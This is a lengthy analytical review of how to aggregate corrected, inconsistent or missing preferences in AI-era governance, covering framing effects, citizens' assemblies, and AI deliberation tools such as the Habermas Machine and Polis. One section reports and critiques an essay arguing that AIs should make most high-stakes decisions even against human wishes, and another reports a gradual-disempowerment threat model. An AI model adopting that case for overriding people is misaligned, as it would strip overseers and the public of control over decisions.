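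The best reply is that authority could come from agreement to the procedure. In Arbital's example, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would accept the other's figure or a compromise, but they can agree to let experiments decide. People who disagree about the future could likewise agree to CEV before anyone knows what it will recommend. The comparison is too favorable to CEV, because an electron has one mass, whereas people's extrapolated wishes may never converge. Still, actual consent to a procedure gives it some authority. Systems that predict what participants would endorse today need that consent too, as does a long reflection, since people today could agree to start one but not to its conclusions.

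### The case for handing decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The blogger goes further than Yudkowsky, arguing that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions by working out what is right. The AIs would follow objective moral truths if there are any. If not, they would seek a compromise among the theories people would hold after reflection, weighted by each theory's share of supporters.

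The argument for putting AIs in charge is that they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with events. Nearly all past societies committed moral atrocities without noticing, so ours probably does too. Advice from AIs would not be enough, because people ignore moral advice they dislike. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a good compromise would have under 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world left to ordinary human decisions would have under 10% of the value of the compromise world. Together, these guesses imply that leaving people in charge would lose more than 99% of the possible value.

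The essay sets conditions for the handover. There should first be strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals, are good at philosophy, and have values that are stable but open to new arguments. They should also be far more intelligent than people and have a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. An early handover should be reversible.

The condition about philosophy is the weakest. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but chess players agree on what counts as winning. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have surpassed them, but philosophers disagree about the questions the AIs are supposed to settle.

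The essay answers the disenfranchisement objection by arguing that most future minds will probably be digital, and that people might neglect them on a vast scale. Humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. The essay also suggests that democratic participation plausibly matters only because it leads to good decisions. The case for the handover depends heavily on this last claim. By the essay's own reasoning, the handover would achieve most where people would reject the AIs' advice, so its authority can't come from people's endorsement.

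Bentham's Bulldog adds that human values will either drift or stay fixed forever, and that locking them in would be terrible. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to preserve today's values. It is less effective against supporters of a long reflection, who accept that values will change but want people to do the changing.

### The argument among company leaders

The subject became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also quoted him as saying that there will be many cases where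 people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both publicly supported human control, without naming Anthropic.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He said that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

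Going by their stated positions, the company leaders agree with each other and disagree with Bentham's Bulldog, because they think it matters who decides as well as how good the decision is. Amodei's distinction leaves a large area unsettled. Mills also cites Amodei's 2024 essay, which describes a possible economy where AIs distribute resources by a standard that could be "derived from human values". Distributing resources could be described as a task, but it is also a large part of governing, and deriving the standard this way resembles extrapolated volition.

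Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls the expectation that AI will take over a "silent consensus". As The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a Harvard lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI lab who fits this description. This person did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option after superintelligence and feared extinction more.

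People could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they depended on human participation. As AI replaces people in one role after another, that dependence weakens, and anyone who resists the change loses out to those who don't. If this is right, a long reflection could fail even while everybody still supported it, because the participants would slowly lose the power to act on their conclusions.

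### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

The political scientist Hélène Landemore wants the public to deliberate before that happens. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), her essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

The essay treats the AI race as a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunters do best by catching a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two labs get 4 each if both slow down, a lab that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lab that slows down alone gets 0. If a lab thinks the other will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which is better than racing only if p is above 75%. Landemore and Tang conclude that the labs and their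 governments need assurance more than coercion. That requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe, and evaluators chosen by the labs cannot fill that role.

Assurance would fail if a lab valued winning alone above a shared slowdown. If racing while its rival slows down were worth 5, a lab would race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back. The essay assumes that a temporary lead is worth less because it might ruin everyone, though some governments may disagree.

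Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a three-stage plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots, some of which reach about a billion people a month, to consult the public and draft a statement within months. People would then debate the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and finally a global assembly that could amend or replace the earlier results. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final text would have no legal force, but ignoring it might damage a government's reputation.

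This process compresses a long reflection into a few years, and each stage can correct the one before. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. That correction took many decades, and people may not have that long if AI develops as fast as she fears.

An assembly also suits some questions better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the focus on randomly selected assemblies and favors studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

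Even this proposal relies partly on prediction. An assembly of 1,000 would include one person in eight million, and the rest of humanity would have to accept its verdict as a sign of what they might have concluded themselves. But its members would be actual people who had changed their minds, or refused to, for reasons they could explain to everyone else. Landemore thinks legitimacy ultimately depends on such justifications, which people can understand and judge.

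## Combining preferences that have been corrected or left unclear

The tests described so far rarely leave every participant with one clear preference. P* leaves two options unranked when a person's choice depends on the wording, correcting a mistake can turn a yes into a no, and preference laundering removes some answers. An assembly or software still has to report a result for the whole group, so someone must decide how to count the people whose answers are unclear, revised or missing.

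### Estimating preferences when each person answers once

Like the extinction study, most surveys ask each person only one version of a question. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) work out how much one can still learn. In their invented example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% consent, but if they have to opt out, 65% let the company use their data.

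The method needs four assumptions:

1. *Frame separability.* The default does not affect which option a customer prefers.
2. *Frame exogeneity.* The default a customer faces is unrelated to how that customer would choose. Assigning defaults at random ensures this.
3. *The consistency principle.* A customer who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. *Frame monotonicity.* The default pulls everyone it affects in the same direction, so no customer would consent under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

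The calculation then runs as it did for the extinction question. The 40% who consent under opt-in and the 35% who refuse under opt-out would choose the same under either default, which makes 75% consistent, and the other 25% go along with whichever default they get. Among the consistent customers, the share who prefer to consent is

40 / (40 + 35) ≈ 53%

The proportion of all customers who prefer to consent is 40% if none of the other 25% do and 65% if all of them do, so the company cannot tell whether most customers want to share their data.

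This range applies only if the 25% have a preference that the default hides. Infante and colleagues would doubt that they do, just as they doubt that Joe secretly ranks cake and fruit. Goldin and Reck accept that the 53% is the final answer for anyone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preference. But that figure covers only three-quarters of the customers, and the company would still have to decide what to do with the other customers' data.

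### Why consistent choosers may not represent everyone else

The people who follow the default would also split 53 to 47 only if consistency were unrelated to preference. The two may be related for two common reasons. Education or experience could affect both what people want and how easily a default sways them. People may also go against a default only when they care enough to make the effort. If those who want privacy care a lot and those who want personalised adverts care only a little, many of the second group will follow the default, and privacy will be more popular among the consistent customers than among all customers.

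A company could investigate this by making the choice easier, for example with simpler privacy controls. In a second set of invented figures from Goldin and Reck, such a change raises consent under opt-in from 40% to 45% and lowers it under opt-out from 65% to 50%. Now 95% of customers choose consistently, and only a quarter of the 20% who have become consistent prefer to consent. The share of all customers who prefer to consent must lie between 45% and 50%, so the 53% majority among the original consistent customers was misleading. This reasoning assumes that the simpler controls change how reliably people choose, not what they want.

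Goldin and Reck also applied their method to real data from a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998 the firm switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out, and enrolment among new employees was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one. By the same arithmetic, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about those who followed the default:

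| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They followed the default because they had too little to gain from overriding it | 69.2% |

The three exact estimates all show a comfortable majority for enrolling, so the firm does not need to decide which assumption is right. But a tool that counted only consistent answers would give well-paid people extra influence and overstate support for enrolling. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to want the pension.

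Most of the consistent choosers among the youngest and lowest-paid employees preferred not to enrol. They may have been impatient, in which case even their consistent choices could be mistakes. They may also have expected to leave within two years, before the employer's contributions became theirs to keep. The data fit the second explanation well, since the groups keenest to enrol were also the most likely to stay two years.

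### A majority that no wording reveals

The monotonicity assumption is plausible for pensions, because few people would enrol only if nobody had enrolled them already. It is much less safe for moral and political questions. An appeal to "our duty to future generations" may win over some people and irritate others. Suppose 100 people would answer two versions of a question like this:

| People | First version | Second version |
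|---|---|---|
| 35 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | No | No |
| 25 | Yes | No |
| 25 | No | Yes |

Each version gives 60 yes and 40 no. Suppose 40 of the 50 people who switch actually prefer no. Then 55 people prefer no, although both versions show a majority for yes. An organiser who gave the two versions to separate groups would also conclude that the wording made no difference, because the totals match.

Goldin and Reck prove that this can happen whenever different people react to a frame in opposite directions. If the two versions produce yes shares of a and b, the true share who prefer yes can be as low as a + b − 1, the smallest possible overlap between the two groups of yes voters, or as high as a + b, up to a limit of 100%. In the 100-person case, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. For the pension plan, one could conclude only that at least 35% of employees preferred to enrol.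 Asking the same people both versions would reveal who switches, though their first answer may influence their second.

Some organisers might instead give each version to half the voters and combine the results. With two options, and as long as the wording pulls people in only one direction, this picks the same winner as counting only the consistent voters. But Goldin and Reck point out that it also pulls the result towards 50%, which matters if a referendum needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 55 voters always say yes, 20 always say no, and 25 say yes to only one version. The combined yes vote is 67.5%, compared with 73.3% among consistent voters, so a proposal that needs 70% would pass only if the other 25 were excluded. Goldin and Reck think that counting only consistent voters may be the best option in such cases. That is reasonable if the other 25 have no real view, but harder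 to justify if they have views that are easy to sway, because they would lose their say in a decision that binds them.

### Unanimity when individual rankings have gaps

An evaluator could leave the missing preferences unestimated and recommend only changes that everyone supports. A Pareto improvement is a change that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Bernheim and Rangel adapt this idea to inconsistent people by using P* in place of preferences. In the simplest version, y improves on x if P* ranks y above x for every person, meaning that nobody ever chooses x when y is available. An option is a *weak generalised Pareto optimum* if no available option improves on it in this way.

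At least one such option always exists, because any option that a participant picks from the full list under some wording qualifies. The participant picked it with everything else available, so P* ranks nothing above it for them, and no alternative can have everyone's support. This also makes the test weak, since even in a consultation of millions, an option passes if one person would pick it from the full list under a single wording.

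Under a stricter version, a change needs to be better for only one person, provided that everyone else ranks it at least as high as the alternative. An indifferent person, who is always happy with either option, then cannot block the change. But an undecided person, who picks x under one wording and y under another, can still block a change from x to y, because they do not rank y at least as high as x. If 99 people always want a new flood barrier and the last person's answer depends on the wording, unanimity yields no recommendation.

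Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if every choice counts, competitive markets with profit-maximising firms produce an optimal result in the weak sense, however erratic the customers are. This is weaker support for markets than it seems, because customers' confused purchases also count as reasons not to change the outcome. The guarantee can fail once the evaluator excludes choices based on misunderstandings. Correcting mistakes can therefore allow unanimity to rank more options, by removing the conflicting choices that left them unranked.

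Even so, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution*, point out that policies that harm nobody are rare, and that rejecting all others amounts to defending the status quo. They propose comparing how well off people are by asking what income, combined with perfect health, would be as good for each person as their present life. Suppose Ana's answers range from $20,000 to $25,000 depending on the frame, and Bo's range from $10,000 to $15,000. Bo is worse off by this measure under every frame, so a government could give him priority without resolving either person's inconsistencies. If the ranges overlapped, the measure would not settle who was worse off. The method can support policies that unanimity would reject, but it relies on a moral judgment that people in perfect health are equally well off if they have equal incomes.

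Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, offers a utilitarian solution. Suppose two pensioners share ten hours of nursing and ten hours of home help, and neither has a stable view about how much nursing matters compared with help. Unanimity does not rule out giving one of them nine hours of nursing and one of help, and the other the reverse, since in some frame each might want to keep what they have. A utilitarian planner who thinks that both pensioners benefit equally from each service, and that each extra hour adds less than the one before, would split both services evenly. An even split is best however much nursing matters compared with help, so the planner does not need to complete either pensioner's ranking.

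The planner must still judge who gains more from an hour of each service, which is difficult even when everyone's preferences are complete. The solution also requires a fixed amount of each service. If the government has to choose between paying for more nursing and paying for more help, the missing comparison matters again. Many decisions about humanity's future are like this, such as how much safety to give up for faster medical progress.

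Gaps do have one theoretical advantage. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that Arrow's theorem does not apply to incomplete rankings. A group could rank one option above another only when every member does. This rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions without a dictator, but it leaves most pairs unranked. The paper also reports a result by Pini and colleagues that only a dictatorship meets Arrow's conditions if every ranking, including the group's, must have an option at least as good as all the others or one at least as bad as all the others. A group that always needs a winner therefore cannot avoid the theorem by leaving other comparisons open.

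Leaving a question open can also represent people's preferences more faithfully than answering it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues that the usual Pareto condition ignores what people leave unexpressed, and proposes a companion condition that requires society to respect their silence too. If none of 100 participants can say whether a longer life is worth a more dangerous world, a collective ranking of the two would hide the fact that they all left the question open.

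### One hundred people and five counts

Governments often cannot leave a question open, and then the treatment of unclear and corrected answers can decide the result. Suppose a country has a limited supply of the treatment that lets people live for five hundred years, and asks 100 citizens whether to share it with a neighbouring country. One version of the question speaks of "sharing the treatment with our neighbours", and the other of "giving away part of our supply". The numbers are invented:

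- 36 people say yes to both versions.
- 34 say no to both.
- 30 say yes to "sharing" and no to "giving away".

The organisers then explain that sharing would mean a two-year wait at home, and they say how many lives it would save abroad. Ten of the 36 yes voters had thought the supply was unlimited, and they switch to no. The 30 undecided people split into 18 yes and 12 no. That makes 26 + 18 = 44 for yes and 34 + 10 + 12 = 56 for no. The organisers then find that 14 of the no votes come from people who want their neighbours to die sooner, and they exclude those votes.

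| What the organisers count | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "sharing" | 66 | 34 | Yes |
| Answers to "giving away" | 36 | 64 | No |
| Only people who answer both versions alike | 36 | 34 | Yes |
| Everyone, after correcting the facts | 44 | 56 | No |
| The same, without the spiteful votes | 44 | 42 | Yes |

The result changes with every row, even though the voting rule is always a simple majority. A more sophisticated rule such as Schulze voting would not help, because with only two options it also picks whichever has more votes.

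If the organisers had changed only the answers of the 30 undecided people, yes would have won by 54 to 46. The result changes when they also correct the answers of the ten people who said yes to both versions because of a false belief. No test of consistency could have found these ten. They violate the consistency principle in Goldin and Reck's method, which cannot detect a mistake that people make in every frame. A tool that asked a question in twenty wordings but never checked what people believed would count them among its most reliable participants.

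One could also try to give the 30 a fair share of influence without correcting anything, by weighting the two wordings as Naik and Reck propose. A weight of p on "sharing" gives yes a total of 36 + 30p, so yes wins only if p is above about 47%. With equal weights, yes wins 51 to 49, so a designer who thought the second wording only slightly more informative could reverse the result.

The final count is just as fragile. If three of the 14 excluded voters were really worried about the wait at home, restoring their votes would make it 45 to 44 for no. The organisers could instead remove the spite without excluding anyone, by asking all 14 how they would vote if they set their hatred aside. No would then win with at least 51 votes if nine or more of them still opposed sharing.

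If organisers apply the moral filter without the factual correction, and all 14 were among the 34 who said no to both versions, the consistent voters would favour sharing by 36 to 20. That is a margin of 16 votes, compared with only two when the facts are corrected. Bernheim's advice to calculate results with and without the suspect choices applies here too, because organisers who publish only one count make a choice that participants can't see.

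### Whether deliberation makes rankings easier to combine

Discussion might reduce these problems, even without producing agreement, by changing the rankings before anyone combines them. Suppose people choose between coal, gas and wind power, and come to see the options as a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. A person's ranking is *single-peaked* on this line if they have a favourite and like other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Ranking wind first, gas second and coal last is single-peaked, but ranking coal first, wind second and gas last is not, because gas is closer to coal than wind is.

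If everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, majority voting cannot go in circles. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option. When only some people fit, one can measure how close the group comes:

S = (the most people who fit any one line) / (everyone)

In Conitzer and colleagues' example, where the majorities formed a cycle, 19 of the 23 voters fit the line A, C, B, so S is about 0.83. The other four rank A first, B second and C last. If these four swapped B and C, everyone would fit the line, and C would beat A by 15 to 8 and B by 14 to 9. A high S makes cycles less likely but, as here, does not rule them out.

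*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation raises S, using nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend discussing the issues and questioning experts, and then answers the questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

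S rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by an average of 0.13 on issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but hardly changed on the three prominent ones. The biggest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

Participants seem to have reached a clearer common view of what they disagreed about, rather than agreement on the best option. By List and colleagues' measure, such agreement increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. Learning probably played a part, because S rose by 0.15 among those who knew more at the end and by 0.05 among those who knew less. The New Haven poll is also evidence that the discussions raised S. Half its participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed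 it second, and in each half most or all of the rise came around the time they discussed it.

The evidence is encouraging but narrow, since nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas. It is unclear how well it applies to questions about the far future. Few people have thought much about five-hundred-year lives, so deliberation could help a lot. But proposals about such lives differ in safety, fairness and freedom at once, and may not be easily ordered along a single dimension. The polls also asked the same questions before and after deliberation, so they do not show whether people's rankings came to depend less on the wording.

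In simulations by Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, deliberation tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Rafiee Rad and Roy add that if people may rate options as equally good, single-peaked rankings are not enough to ensure a coherent result. The rankings must be *single-plateaued*, which allows a person to have several neighbouring favourites. Deliberation tended to bring the simulated rankings closer to that pattern.

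Rankings that are easier to combine are not necessarily better. In List and colleagues' data, the option that beat all others head to head changed on eight of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, building wind or solar plants won before the weekend and energy conservation won afterwards, with the same people and the same voting rule. To prefer the later result, an electricity company would need to believe that the participants had learned something relevant to the choice, and a higher value of S does not establish that.

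## How AI deliberation tools select preferences

In the invented vote on sharing a life-extending treatment, the organisers could make all five counts and compare them. People who run a consultation with AI deliberation software often can't, because its designers have already decided what the software records as a preference and when it changes or drops one.

AI deliberation tools appeal to organisers because they might ease Fishkin's trilemma, the difficulty of combining mass participation, equal voice and careful discussion. As Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 assessment of AI mediation, a mass vote provides participation and equality but doesn't require careful thought. Online forums combine participation with discussion, but organised groups can dominate them. Fishkin's own deliberative polls achieve equality and careful discussion but are hard to scale up. Software can process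 a thousand opinions at once, which no human mediator could do. To combine them, it must first convert each person's wishes into a form it can count.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

Google DeepMind named its mediator after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five. Each question took about 15 minutes:

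1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually a position and a reason for it.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the statements that come out on top.
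5. Participants rank those statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

Steps 3 and 4 simulate an election using predicted votes. With 32 candidate statements and five participants, the reward model makes 160 predictions before anyone votes. According to Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, the group then ranks the top four, so the other 28 would drop out on predictions alone. Suppose three of the five participants would put one statement first, but the model mispredicts two of those preferences and the statement finishes fifth. Participants never see it, so they can't vote for it. They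 can only use their critiques to describe what is missing and hope that a revised draft includes it.

The real votes are therefore a check on the final choice but not on the shortlist. People also vote on statements rather than policies. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. In the treatment example, both sides might endorse the statement "any plan must be fair to patients here and abroad", but a government deciding whether to share the treatment would learn very little from their agreement.

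### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, 439 people formed 75 groups, and one member of each group was trained to act as a mediator and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, which affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

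The critiques helped produce statements that people preferred. Across three sets of participants, 1,692 people in all, participants chose the revised statement over the first one in 64% to 68% of final choices. People might simply prefer whatever they have worked on longer, so the researchers asked another 245 participants to write critiques and then rank revised statements that took the critiques into account against ones that ignored them. The statements that took the critiques into account ranked higher.

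Participants' own positions also moved. In one set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people, who read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, did not converge in this way. The group statements, or the process of working on them, seem to have caused the convergence.

It is less clear whose preference the final statement expresses. Participants said that it captured their current view better than their original opinion did in 67% of rounds, but they also said that their view had not changed in 60% of rounds. So in at least 27% of rounds, participants said both that their view had stayed the same and that the machine's text expressed it better than their own. The machine may have written more clearly than people can in five minutes, or people may readily accept a well-written text as their own view. The survey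 can't distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, in which 200 people who mirrored the British population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, so the majority changed sides. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not move. Participants considered each other's reasons but had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, so their views may differ from those of people who had studied the evidence.

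### Extra weight for the minority

To find out whose opinions went into a statement, the researchers used a language model to place each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. A weight of 0 for minority opinions would put a statement at the majority's position, and a weight of 1 would put it at the minority's. The first statements gave minority opinions an average weight of 0.29, which matched minorities' average share of their groups (29%). After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

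Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision responds to those objections. In their 2026 assessment, they describe the result as a tendency to over-weight minority views. One can defend the extra weight as a rough measure of how much people care, since those who mind most have a reason to write the strongest critiques. But the machine has no test for whether an objection comes from better information, a deeper concern or stubbornness.

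### What the machine corrects

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that ill-informed or harmful opinions can produce an ill-informed or harmful statement. To reduce the risk of harmful statements, the researchers screened the roughly 5,500 questions in their collection for any likely to provoke offensive comments. This excludes some subjects but doesn't filter the opinions people write about the rest. The machine also doesn't ask anyone the same question in two ways to check whether their answers are consistent. Participants can correct mainly its interpretation of their views. The machine therefore selects preferences for acceptability, meaning whether a group will endorse them after one round of criticism, and these preferences can still be uninformed, inconsistent or malicious.

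Acceptability is a fair standard only if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues warn that it may mispredict the preferences of people who write non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The simulated election gives each predicted ballot the same weight, but the ballots predicted for articulate people will more often be correct. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking them a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. Both proposals would bring the count closer to participants' real preferences, but they would also take up time that the software is supposed to save.

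Two further problems may grow with the size of the group. A statement that has to please a thousand people may be short and bland. The machine also relies on people being sincere, so someone who expects a compromise could write a more extreme opinion than they hold to pull the statement their way.

### Polis counts real votes

Polis is an open-source platform that public bodies have used in Taiwan, Finland, Britain and elsewhere. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and they can submit their own statements. The software turns the votes into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together, then sorts the participants into groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that this can put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

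*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that finds agreement among positions people wrote themselves from AI that generates consensus statements. It favours the first, because the second may replace human deliberation. The distinction is a good one, but the people who build and run a platform like Polis also affect what it finds, as Gelauff (2026) showed in *It Takes Three to Converse* by analysing 6.5 million votes from 119 conversations.

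The median conversation had 128 statements, while participants typically voted on about 32, so a great deal depends on which ones they see. Polis shows a statement more often if people have agreed with it. Other things being equal, a statement's priority is proportional to

((A + 1) / (S + 2))²

Here A is the number of agree votes and S is the number of all votes, including passes. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has a priority of (11/12)², and one that everyone opposes has (1/12)², so the first is 121 times as likely to be shown next. After 30 votes the ratio is 961. An opinion that a few early voters reject can therefore be shown very rarely afterwards, even if later participants would have liked it. A software bug gave all statements equal priority between March 2025 and July 2026.

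Polis also records some preferences that nobody expressed. It counts a statement's author as agreeing with it, though people may submit a statement just to see how others react. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their views and, in 18.5% of the cases with enough data, predicted that the author disagreed with their own statement. Such predictions are often wrong for individuals. Polis could avoid assuming agreement by asking authors to vote on their own statements.

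Moderators can reject a statement after people have voted on it, and the map then ignores those votes. In Gelauff's data, about 161,000 votes that people cast on others' statements were ignored this way. Rejecting a statement for being hateful is preference laundering, but rejecting one because it is a duplicate or off topic is ordinary tidying. Participants aren't told whether a moderator accepted or rejected their statement, so they have little chance to object.

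Even the number of groups depends on the software. Polis looks for two to five groups, so it can't report that the public forms a single one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff claims that the new numbers are also reasonable, not that they are better.

Polis can also highlight statements that win support across groups, an approach called *bridging*. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, one statement has the support of 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, and another has the support of 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. A bridging rule selects the second. If the parties are the same size, the first has more support overall, at 45% compared with 32.5%. Bridging is a sensible way to look for cooperation, but a reader could easily mistake the statement it selects for the most popular view.

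Polis takes votes at face value, except those on rejected statements. It has one advantage for anyone who wants to apply P*. If participants submit the same proposal in two wordings, some people will vote on both, and an analyst can see who answers consistently. Polis itself treats the two wordings as unrelated statements.

### Generative social choice and its guarantee

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. The method in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements, each meant to express a different view in full. It is meant to guarantee a place on the list for the views of any large enough group of like-minded people.

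Suppose there are n people and the list has room for k statements. For each person i and statement α, let uᵢ(α) measure how completely α captures that person's view. The method asks a language model to predict uᵢ(α) from what person i has written. It also asks the model to write a statement that makes the r-th highest uᵢ(α) in a group as large as possible.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process first searches for the statement that makes its 20th most satisfied reader as satisfied as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats these steps with the remaining people until it has five statements.

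Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that one can divide people equally among the statements so that no group is ignored in the following sense:

- The group has at least n/k members.
- Some possible statement α exists for which uᵢ(α) is at least θ for every member.
- Every member's assigned statement scores below θ.

If 20 people would all rate some unwritten statement at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them must therefore be assigned a statement that they rate 4 or higher. This protects a large minority from being left out completely, but the protection is rather weak because the other 19 can still be badly represented.

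The proof assumes that the language model answers both kinds of request perfectly, so the guarantee depends on how accurate its predictions are. Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, using the opinions of 100 Americans to write five statements. They then showed the statements to a new sample of 100 people and matched each person to one. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked statements from a simple prompt about as much, so the main reason to use the more elaborate method is its guarantee.

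A follow-up, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), addresses lists that misrepresent how common each view is. If 90 people support a policy and 10 oppose it, a list with one statement for each side makes opinion look evenly split. The follow-up's version of the guarantee ties the space a view gets to the share of people who hold it.

The method preserves disagreements that a consensus statement might hide, but it does not filter out false beliefs or malice. In the treatment example, 14 of 100 citizens opposed sharing because they wanted their neighbours to die sooner. A list of five statements does not guarantee a place to any group smaller than 20, so those 14 would not be entitled to one. With eight statements, the threshold falls to 12.5, and the group would be entitled to a place.

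### Habermolt and the cost of not asking

All these tools need people to write or vote whenever a new question comes up. An *AI representative* takes part on a person's behalf, so the person can have a say on many more questions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where these representatives deliberate with each other.

An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes in a file called its *memory*. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the group statements, and can propose one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. Users can edit everything afterwards, and a weekly email flags the contribution that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

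Reusing one memory for many questions presupposes that people have settled preferences that carry over from one context to the next, much like assuming that Joe has a true ranking of cake and fruit. Habermolt also puts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents look again, so A, B, C, D becomes A, B, E, C, D. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but the Schulze method then counts it as though the user preferred E to C.

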